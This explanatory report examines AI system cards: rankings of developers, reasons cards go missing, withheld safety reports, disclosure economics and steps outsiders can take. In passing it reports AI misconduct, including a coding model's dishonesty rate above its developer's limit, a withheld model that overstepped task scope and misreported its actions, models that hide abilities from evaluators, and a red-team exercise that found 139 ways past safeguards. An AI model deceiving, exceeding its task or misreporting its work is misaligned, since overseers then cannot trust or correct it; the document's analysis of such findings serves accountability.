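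The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies as well as their documents, so a company can lose marks for weak governance or little safety research even if its latest system card is complete. Anthropic has the highest overall grade and leads five of the six domains, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all fail. OpenAI leads the sixth domain, risk assessment, because it has a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers.

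### One company, two opposite scores

xAI is among the best companies in one scorecard and fails another. Mamirov and colleagues put it at about 80 per cent for documentation, level with Microsoft and Anthropic, while most providers scored below 60. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade and placed it seventh.

The high score in the Atlas is easier to understand after looking at the points available for the subjects that xAI covered in its Grok 4.1 card:

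| Entry in the Atlas | Points available |
|---|---|
| Weapons risks | 5 |
| Cyber risk | 5 |
| Disallowed content | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 4 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 |
| Refusals | 1 |
| Training data and its processing | 13 |
| **Total** | **34** |

A short card with specific details about each of these could earn up to a third of all the points. The language models give points for detail, not for good results. xAI published a dishonesty rate for Grok Code Fast 1 that was above the company's own limit, but a figure that specific could still earn credit for documenting deception. A reviewer judging how safely the company behaves could count the same figure heavily against xAI.

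Timing may account for some of the disagreement, since an Atlas score from December 2025 can't reflect anything xAI did in 2026. In the previous edition of the AI Safety Index, xAI ranked fourth, and the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI and Z.ai had begun to share more about how they assess risks. xAI then dropped to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

Anthropic does well on both scorecards, but xAI's scores differ so much that it makes sense to use each only for what it measures. The Atlas suggests that xAI had published a good deal about its models by late 2025, while the AI Safety Index suggests that its conduct didn't reassure reviewers. Neither shows whether xAI will have published a system card for the next Grok model by release day.

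### Why developers publish such different amounts

Chinese law requires developers to test their models, but mainly for the government. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a set of tests that companies must run and submit. Most of the testing concerns political and social content. In 2023, companies delayed releases by three to six months while regulators were writing the rules, so the system can be strict, but it doesn't produce a public system card about weapons or cyberattacks.

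China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities. But according to SemiAnalysis, it creates no binding duties based on a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers commended other Chinese requirements that a count of safety cards leaves out, including incident reporting and labels for AI-generated content.

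The EU leads on regulation, yet Mistral, its top AI company, came last in the summer 2026 index. The law may also explain part of this contrast, which the institute calls "European dissonance". Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send their detailed reports to the AI Office, so a company could satisfy the regulator and still look secretive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the index grades much more than publication.

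A good system card takes specialist staff and computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation among the uses for which Chinese companies lack access to leading chips. This is a fair excuse for a small developer that has to choose between training a model and testing it thoroughly, but a weak one for Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent. Some tests are also cheap compared with a product launch, such as the $6,000 biology run on GPT-5.2 Pro.

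**Open weights.** A developer that lets anyone download its model may feel that it has already been transparent, since outsiders can run their own tests. It also follows the customs of software sharing, where documentation mostly covers how to run the model. Mamirov and colleagues found that, of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, more than 90 covered architecture, computing needs and test scores, but only about 65 mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

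A developer can't recall open weights after releasing them, which is a reason to test the model more beforehand. The developer can still write a system card. Meta covered severe risks and safeguards in its documents for Llama 4, an open-weight model.

Competition is one possible reason for a missing system card. Mamirov and colleagues argue that companies in a hurry treat documentation as less important than the product, and that closed developers worry about revealing their training methods or data. In China, the state adds to the pressure with a plan, cited by Antipov, to bring the use of new AI devices and agents above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. Haste can explain a card that is a few days late or has errors, but it can't easily explain one that is still missing months later, when the engineers have moved on to the next model.

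Some differences reflect what a company wants from the document. SpaceXAI writes its Grok cards mainly for customers, while Anthropic also uses some of its cards to publish research, which makes them much longer. Google's short cards suit business customers, but specialists have to look elsewhere for more detail. Mamirov and colleagues add that engineers, safety staff and communications teams often work separately, so a company may have results that nobody has written up for the public.

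An outsider can test any of these explanations by looking for a company in the same position that published more. Z.ai is subject to the same Chinese rules as the other eight companies in the SemiAnalysis count, but it came closest to publishing an assessment of dangerous capabilities. SpaceXAI and Anthropic are both subject to California's SB 53, but only Anthropic has published an alignment assessment of about 90 pages. In both cases, the law left companies some choice about what to publish.

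## Safety documents that were written but not released

When a model comes out without a card, people often suspect that the developer has one and is hiding it. That is only one of four possible situations, and they all look the same from outside:

| Situation | Evidence that would establish it | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the tests | An admission by the developer, or testimony from staff who would have run them | Most of the tests for GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI said it had not repeated |
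| The developer ran tests but did not write them up | A statement from someone with access to the results, or dated results published later | Possibly Grok 4 in July 2025 |
| Staff drafted a card and the company held it back | The draft, messages about it, or testimony from someone who read it | None confirmed |
| A regulator or reviewer got a full report, and the public got a summary or nothing | A law or policy that requires the report, or confirmation from the recipient | Model Reports under the EU's Code of Practice |

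In the first situation, even the company doesn't know how dangerous its model is. In the second, somebody has the scores, but perhaps nobody has had to explain why they justify a release. Accusing a company of the third is much more serious, because it means the company finished a card and chose not to tell its customers what it knew. The fourth situation may be lawful.

A single release can also involve more than one of these cases. A developer might skip its cyber tests but run its biology tests and send those results only to a government institute.

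### The search for a card that was held back

As of the end of November 2026, no public evidence appears to show that a developer drafted a card for a released frontier model and never published it. The closest case may be Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google told reporters in April 2025 that a report was "forthcoming". Google might have had a draft by then, or only a plan to write one. It published a card two weeks later.

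Lawsuits can reveal unpublished safety documents because they can force companies to produce internal records. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that the company had abandoned its non-profit mission, went to trial in California in spring 2026. OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether he knew anything about the company's "safety card". According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk smiled and replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" The question was about what Musk knew of OpenAI's safety practices, and his answer is not evidence that any safety document went unpublished.

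The trial was also unlikely to produce such evidence. Musk failed to keep xAI's safety record out of it, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), so lawyers could ask about that record. But the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

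Staff have also spoken to reporters about their fears over unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was outrunning human control. Developers don't normally have to publish a system card for an unreleased model, so these accounts don't establish that anyone has withheld one.

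OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and for telling users what it had done. It did better than earlier models at persisting when a task became difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had clearly tested the model and may have partly written a system card, but nobody has confirmed that a draft exists. OpenAI could still publish the test results, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

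### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

The best-documented claim about a developer's internal safety report comes from Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns.

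Kim alleges that he studied Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups, and confirmed that the latest model systematically discriminated against some of them. In about August 2025, he wrote a report on this and sent it to xAI's legal department. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him, received a copy. Kim also presented his findings to the safety team, the head of legal and, later, Musk. Ba fired him on 15 September, while he was preparing a demonstration for that week.

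If this is true, xAI had a written safety finding that it did not publish in that form. But Kim does not describe the report as a draft model card or allege that xAI suppressed one, and companies write many internal reports that they never intend to publish. It is more useful to check whether the model's card included the findings. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in the same month, so readers can look there for results on racial discrimination.

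Kim also claims that Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 before its release in July 2025. He says that around August, Ba misrepresented aspects of "Grok Code 1" to avoid tests required by EU law, until Musk intervened. That model is probably Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model whose dishonesty rate exceeded xAI's own limit. Kim doesn't specify what Ba misrepresented, which tests were involved, or whether xAI ran them after Musk intervened. xAI's card for Grok Code Fast 1 contains safety results, so the company ran at least some tests on it.

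The evidence so far is Kim's own account, which no court has tested. He was close enough to the work to know about it, and he names the people who received his report, so xAI could easily contradict him if he had invented it. He also has a financial interest, because he is seeking damages that include lost equity. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), he filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market debut. Bad publicity could do the most harm at that time.

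xAI and SpaceX had not publicly responded by 11 June, as Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, reported. Companies often say little about a lawsuit in its first days, so that silence is weak evidence for either side.

### Grok 4: tests without a published report

When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, critics claimed that the company had not tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI and a director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, disputed this in a post on X. Nolan quotes him as saying that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals".

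Nolan presents the post as a denial that xAI had done no safety testing. Hendrycks's quoted words support a more specific claim, that xAI had run at least some tests for severe risks. They don't show which tests it ran, whether it finished them before the launch, or how the model scored. They also don't answer two questions from Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who criticised the release: whether xAI had done the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

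As an adviser, Hendrycks was in a position to know, though he also had a reason to defend the company. Kim's complaint gives Hendrycks's claim some indirect support. Kim alleges that in about July 2025 he asked for "stronger bio-risk evaluations", which suggests xAI already had weaker ones. But Kim is not entirely independent, because he is now president of the Center for AI Safety.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after 9 July, the release date given by Kim's lawyers. It has results on three subjects: the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and knowledge that could help with weapons or hacking. AI Lab Watch described it as xAI's first model card.

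xAI had never published a system card, so it may not have had anyone writing one in July. That makes a hidden draft less likely, but xAI didn't tell Nolan whether a card existed, so nobody outside the company can rule it out.

The August card doesn't prove that all its results existed at launch either. Kim alleges that he moved to the safety team full-time after Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July and helped to collect data on catastrophic risks, so some of the testing may have happened while the public was already using the model. Outsiders can establish only that, in July 2025, an adviser claimed xAI had run tests and xAI had not published any results.

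### The US government's unpublished red-teaming study

There is much better evidence that a US government study of AI systems was finished and never published. At a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days trying to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. They found 139 new ways to do it, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The exercise was part of the ARIA programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST worked with Humane Intelligence, which specialises in testing AI.

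In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, one of the participants confirmed that the group had documented the flaws it found and the methods it used in a report that "was never published". Wired described the study in August 2025.

It is less certain why the study was withheld. The Decoder reports that officials withheld it for political reasons. The participant only hints at this, noting that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president that month, and new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects. NIST could also have worried about publishing working attacks, but that would only be a reason to remove those details from the report. The government's own guidelines have since called for this kind of testing, which makes the continued secrecy harder to justify.

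Some information came out in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, an October 2025 paper that discusses the design and findings of three large red-teaming exercises, including the one at the Arlington conference. The paper attributes that exercise to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although the press had already named NIST.

The paper also covers an online exercise that NIST's programme ran in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and participants tried to make three language models break their rules as often as possible. The organisers wanted a large, varied group because people with different backgrounds try different attacks.

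To judge how weak the systems were from the 139 successful methods, a reader would also need to know how many attempts failed, how serious the results were, and which system each method worked on. The developers could have used the full report to fix the problems, and their customers could have used even a redacted version to ask the developers whether they had.

This case shows that government testing doesn't guarantee publication. A government held the document, so the case isn't evidence that any developer withheld its own card.

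### When a developer may lawfully withhold information

California's SB 53 allows a developer to redact a transparency report when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full text for five years.

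An acceptable note might read, "We removed two paragraphs on prompts that got past our biology filters, to protect public safety." A report with an unexplained gap would probably not meet the rule. The rule also does not let a developer skip the report altogether, because it applies to passages in a published document.

The act also exempts large developers' confidential reports on internal use from the state's public-records law, so outsiders can't use a records request to learn what a company reported about an unreleased model.

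When a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice has to publish a summary of its Model Report, the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the test results and safeguards. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as at least as safe as one already assessed. So the AI Office might hold hundreds of pages about a model without the public seeing any of them.

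Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which are general reports on the risks from its models, with redactions. In some circumstances, the policy calls for outside experts to review a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. This is a good arrangement if the reviewers are independent, because they can tell readers whether the redacted passages would change the conclusion. Without such a review, readers have to trust Anthropic on that question.

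An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the government has kept its testing framework confidential. Neither side has to publish the results or confirm that a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

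OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell from this whether the government found a problem, whether OpenAI fixed it, or what standard the model had to meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology has asked the White House to release the framework, which would at least reveal that standard. There may be good reasons to keep an individual result secret, such as an unrepaired flaw, but they hardly apply to the whole framework.

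### What an outsider can still ask for

A company that refuses to release a document can often still answer questions about it without revealing anything sensitive. The questions should be specific enough to separate the four situations:

1. Which dangerous-capability tests did you run on the released model, and when did you finish each one?
2. Is there a written report of the results, and did the people who approved the release read it?
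3. Has a regulator or outside reviewer received a fuller version than the public?
4. What have you left out of the public version, and what is the reason for each omission?
5. When will you publish the rest?

A company that says only "We tested the model extensively" has answered none of these questions. If it gives dates for its tests but says there is no written report, that suggests the second situation in the table. If it confirms that a report exists but won't publish it, an outsider can report both facts and ask for a redacted copy. If it doesn't reply, all four situations remain possible.

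Other people may be able to confirm part of the answer. An external evaluator can sometimes disclose that it tested a model, and when, even if its contract prevents it from publishing the scores. A regulator may refuse to discuss a particular company but explain which reports the law requires.

Anyone can request the government study from NIST under the US Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold some internal drafts and commercial secrets, but it would have to identify the legal exemption it used, which would be more informative than the current speculation about politics.

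Kim's August 2025 report could become public if either side submits it as evidence in court and the judge does not seal it. xAI's formal answer to the complaint should show which of his allegations the company disputes.

Anyone who receives a leaked draft should check its date, which model version it covers, and whether the company later published the same results elsewhere. An early draft may contain mistakes that staff corrected before release, so a difference between the draft and the published card does not by itself prove that the company hid a result, but it is a reason to ask the company what changed.

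## What a missing card tells an outsider

Most outsiders will never see a leaked draft or a court filing, so they have to judge a missing card from its absence alone, often within days of the release. Bad test results are only one of at least six possible reasons a card is missing.

### Six explanations and how to tell them apart

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
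| Haste | The card appears within days, perhaps with errors that the developer soon corrects | The card is still missing months later |
| No testing | The developer won't name any tests or give their dates; the results it publishes later come from tests it ran after launch | An external evaluator confirms that it tested the model before release |
| Bad results | The developer finished its tests before launch but held back the scores; it tightens safeguards or access soon afterwards without explaining why | Outside tests, including some without safeguards, find the model no more dangerous than documented rivals |
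| Legal caution | The developer publishes less about all its models after a lawsuit or a new law | It publishes detailed results for other models at the same time |
| Belief that the model adds no risk | The developer says so and names the earlier card that applies | The model has had further training, or scores higher than the one in that card |
| Indifference | The developer published no cards for earlier models, ignores questions, and has plenty of capability scores on its launch page | It has usually published on time |

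Several of these can be true at once. A company that believes its model is harmless has little reason to spend money testing that belief. OpenAI probably thought the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was enough for GPT-5.4 Pro. Parv Mahajan and his co-author, who drew attention to the gap in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, would also have bet "significant money" that OpenAI had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking.

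Legal caution is a weaker explanation for a missing card than it used to be. A lawyer might worry that a plaintiff will quote the card in court, or that a careless sentence will break SB 53's rule against materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But since January 2026 a large developer can also face a penalty for publishing nothing, so a cautious lawyer should now prefer a short card to none.

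If a system card is still missing two months after a release, an outsider can rule out haste as the reason, but not much else. To choose among the other explanations, the outsider needs a statement, a dated result or a witness.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

Economists have argued that a seller who keeps quiet about its product must be hiding the worst. Suppose five developers have each tested a model and got safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers will pay more for a safer model but can't see the scores. If nobody publishes, they treat every model as average, a 3.

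1. The developer with a 5 publishes, because customers would otherwise value its model at 3.
2. The four silent developers now average 2.5, so the one with a 4 gains by publishing.
3. The other three average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes.
4. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes.
5. Only the developer with a 1 is still silent, and customers can work out its score.

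This process is called unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it doesn't depend on competition. He imagined a single seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have truthfully promised "at least three". A promise of at least six likewise means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. The seller can't gain from vagueness and might as well give the exact number.

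*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can leave out facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

Some of this argument's assumptions must fail for AI. If they all held, every developer with a tolerable result would publish it without being legally required to, and a missing card would identify the worst model on the market. Yet OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and nobody sensible concluded that it was the most dangerous model available.

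### Which assumptions hold for AI releases

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling. The ones below matter most for AI.

The first assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. This is nearly true for a large developer that already has its results, since writing them up costs little compared with a product launch. It is less true if the write-up would reveal valuable methods. Costs also change what customers can infer from silence. If publishing cost each of the five developers the equivalent of 0.6 points, the developer with a 2 would stay silent, because it would gain only half a point by distinguishing itself from the developer with a 1. Customers could then infer that a silent developer had a low score, but not that it had the lowest.

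Another assumption is that disclosures are truthful and easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's statement that it tested a model extensively is like the doctor's claim. A score on a named public test is easier to check, but outsiders often can't repeat the test because they only have the version that refuses harmful requests. False statements carry some legal risk in California, so the assumption partly holds.

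The argument also requires the seller to know its own product's quality and the buyer to know that it does. Developers often don't meet this condition, which helps those with bad results conceal them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers are reluctant to release what they know. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises his result as showing that if some sellers are uninformed, those with low quality can hide among them.

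Suppose five more developers enter the invented market without testing their models, which would average 3 if tested. The developers whose models scored 1 and 2 now stay silent as well. Customers see seven silent developers, whose models average (15 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.6. Both of the bad models therefore look better than they are, even though neither developer has lied.

Inconclusive tests have a similar effect. According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear answer can announce good results and stay silent about bad ones, because buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Dangerous-capability tests are often open to interpretation, so developers can easily be in the same position.

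Readers also have to notice that a card is missing. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro without a system card in December 2025. Mahajan and his co-author guessed that it was the best available model for some sensitive biology tasks until Claude Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks later, yet they knew of nobody who had remarked on the missing card in that time. If specialists can miss such a gap, ordinary customers are unlikely to notice it and press the developer to fill it.

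Finally, the theory requires buyers to be willing to pay for better quality, and they may not be willing to pay for safety from catastrophic misuse. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims are mostly not the people who bought the model. Some customers might even prefer a model with a worrying cyber score, because the same ability helps them defend their own systems. Developers may therefore have less commercial reason than the theory suggests to hide alarming results or publish reassuring ones.

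### How people respond to silence in an experiment

Even where the other assumptions hold, the theory works only if readers treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. One participant had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, who then had to act. The theory predicted that participants would disclose almost everything.

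The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Withholding bad news benefited the senders because many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

A laboratory game is much simpler than choosing an AI model, and researchers who regularly read system cards are probably more suspicious than the average participant. But the point about feedback is worrying for AI, because customers who pick a model without a card rarely find out what the card would have contained, and so have little chance to learn to be less trusting.

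Developers watch how people react. If journalists treat a frank report of a bad result more harshly than a missing report, the next developer has a reason to publish less.

### How far a missing card should change your mind

An outsider can estimate how much to infer from a missing card by comparing how often developers omit it when they have a serious finding to hide with how often they omit it when they don't. A "serious finding" here means a test result that should have led to stronger safeguards or a delay. All the rates in this part are invented.

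Suppose that 100 of 1,000 releases have a serious finding, and that the card is missing for 50 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the other 900. Then 230 releases have no card, 50 with a serious finding and 180 without one. An outsider who sees that a release has no card should therefore raise the probability of a serious finding from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent, roughly double.

Now suppose almost nobody publishes, and the card is missing in 98 per cent of the serious cases and 96 per cent of the others. The probability that a case with no card is serious is then 98/(98 + 864), or 10.2 per cent. That is barely above the 10 per cent base rate, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the missing card.

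The table adds a market where nearly everyone publishes. Its last column shows the highest the probability could go, if every developer with a serious finding left out the card:

| Publishing in the market | Card missing: serious finding / other releases | Probability of a serious finding if the card is missing | If there is a card | Highest possible if the card is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
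| Nearly universal | 20% / 2% | 53% | 8.3% | 85% |
| Common | 50% / 20% | 22% | 6.5% | 36% |
| Rare | 98% / 96% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The last column doesn't depend on assumptions about how secretive developers are. Where 96 per cent of harmless releases have no card, a missing card can't raise the probability above 10.4 per cent, even if every developer with bad news withholds its card. A missing card is therefore strong evidence only where publishing is the norm. The case where publishing is rare resembles the Chinese market, where SemiAnalysis found a published result for 3.6 per cent of releases. The Indian Express noted that companies there could have tested privately.

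An outsider can judge a missing card against the developer's own past practice. Anthropic's stated practice is to publish a card with each major release, so a missing one would be surprising and would need explaining. OpenAI had been releasing Pro variants without separate cards since at least o3-pro, so the missing card for GPT-5.4 Pro was weak evidence of anything specific to that model, though it still left a gap in what customers knew.

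A card's absence can become stronger evidence of a serious finding as time passes. Suppose that 60 days after release, the card is still missing in 30 per cent of cases with a serious finding but only 5 per cent of the others, because developers who were merely late have now published theirs. The probability of a serious finding when the card is missing is then 40 per cent, up from 22 per cent on release day.

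The starting probability also matters. With missing rates of 50 and 20 per cent, an outsider who starts at 2 per cent, perhaps because the model is weaker than several older ones, should finish at about 5 per cent. For a model that leads every public test of hacking, 30 per cent might be a fairer starting point, and the missing card would raise it to 52 per cent.

An outsider should also worry that nobody tested the model. Suppose that, of the 900 other releases in the common case, 150 had no safety tests, and that 120 of those had no card. The 230 releases without cards would then consist of 50 with a serious finding, 120 with no tests and 60 with reassuring results that nobody published. A missing card would raise the probability that nobody tested the model from 15 per cent to 52 per cent. On these numbers, it is much better evidence of missing tests than of bad results. Some of the untested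 models might still have produced a serious finding if anyone had looked.

### Two opposite mistakes

When a card is missing, an outsider can accurately say that the developer has given no public evidence that the model is safe, whatever the reason for the missing card. Some people go further and treat the missing card as proof that the model is dangerous. On the invented numbers for a market where publishing is common, they would be wrong about the test results in 78 per cent of cases. Critics who call every undocumented model dangerous will also find it harder to get attention when they have real evidence.

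A long card does not prove that a model is safe. Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky to release widely. In the invented market where publishing is common, learning that a release has a card lowers the probability of a serious finding only from 10 to 6.5 per cent. Of the 770 releases with a card, 50 have a serious finding, and an outsider can identify them only by reading the cards.

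In a variation of Milgrom's model that applies well to long documents, the buyer has time to take in only some of the facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has run 30 comparable tests and puts the best ten in its summary. A reader who knows this should assume that the other 20 results are no better than the worst of the ten, but a reader who doesn't know how many tests there were can't draw that conclusion. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could detect missing information and left the harder case, where the buyer can't, for later work. An AI developer could largely solve this problem by stating how many safety tests it ran and listing them all, including the ones it doesn't report in full.

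### Would mandatory cards become paperwork?

Some critics of disclosure laws expect companies to produce whatever the form requires and learn nothing from it. The research that Dranove and Jin review partly supports this objection, although none of it concerns AI. A drug company required to disclose everything it learns about side effects might run fewer studies of them. Hospital report cards may have led some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improves their figures but not their care. If a law covers only one aspect of quality, companies may invest in that aspect and neglect the rest.

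Each of these problems could arise with safety cards. A developer that must publish its test results has less reason to run a test it might fail, or to work hard to bring out the model's full abilities. It could concentrate on a few familiar refusal tests and neglect the behaviour of agents. California already lets developers below the revenue threshold publish a transparency report with no safety results. Writing a safety card also takes time from specialists who could be testing the model.

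One theoretical argument against mandatory disclosure doesn't fit AI. The argument is that if cost is the only reason sellers don't disclose, a mandate is wasteful, because buyers can already infer roughly what they need to know. But AI developers also stay silent because they haven't run the tests, because readers don't notice, or because the people at risk aren't the customers. Dranove and Jin report that many theorists find mandatory disclosure can leave consumers better off when markets fail in ways like these.

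A mandate with a fixed list of contents also makes omissions easier to see. Unravelling fails partly because readers don't know what a developer could have told them. If every card must include a comparison with human experts, readers can notice when one is missing and be sceptical about that item, instead of judging the developer's silence as a whole. Once every developer publishes a card, readers can no longer learn anything from the fact that one exists, but they can still learn from what it omits.

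Even a reluctant disclosure can be useful. AI Lab Watch caught xAI breaking its own honesty limit because xAI had published the figure. Disclosure can also lead to stricter rules. A 2000 law in the United States made disclosure of cars' rollover risks mandatory, and Dranove and Jin credit that disclosure with encouraging the minimum safety standards that followed in 2005.

The paperwork objection is strongest against a law that requires a document but no tests. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by making large developers follow their own frameworks, so a company that has promised a biology test can't skip it. But the company can write a vaguer promise next time. The objection is a reason to write the requirement carefully rather than to have none. A mandate works better if it specifies the subjects that developers must test and lets an outside body inspect the evidence.

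### What an outsider can do next

An outsider's first step is to send the developer written questions with a deadline, since a dated refusal is more useful than a phone call. If the company says an older card covers the model, the outsider can ask what has changed since that card. The answer can turn a vague belief that the model adds no risk into a checkable claim.

While waiting, an outsider can look for reports on the sites of external evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio or METR, because a developer may not link to an unflattering report. It matters which checkpoint they tested and whether the safeguards were on. The lack of a report is weak evidence, because these groups test only some models and can't always publish what they find.

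Quick tests of the public model can answer some practical questions. A specialist team might run the small set of biology, cyber and misalignment tests that Mahajan and his co-author proposed. A business can test for failures that would affect it, for example by hiding a harmless instruction in a document and checking whether the model obeys it, or by giving it an impossible task and checking whether it claims success. If none of 50 varied attempts produces a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 6 per cent, so a small test is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Customers shouldn't try to extract weapons information themselves, because doing so may break the terms of service and few of them could judge whether the answers were correct.

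If a developer appears to have owed a public document, an outsider can report the omission to the regulator, which for SB 53 is the California Attorney General. A useful complaint gives the model's exact name, the first day of public access, archived copies of the relevant pages, a list of where the sender looked, and the reasons for thinking the law covers the developer. If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, an outsider can write to the AI Office.

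Where no law applies, an elected representative may be more help. A commenter on the LessWrong post about GPT-5.4 Pro claims that a single meeting with them led Stacey Travers, an Arizona state representative, to introduce a transparency bill. The bill may not pass, but a meeting takes little effort.

A business can limit its use of the model without knowing why the card is missing. It can stay with an older, documented model for a few weeks, or try the new one only on tasks where a person checks the output. It can also keep the model away from customer data and block it from running commands or sending messages. If waiting costs $5,000 and a serious failure would cost $500,000, waiting is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that failure by more than one percentage point.
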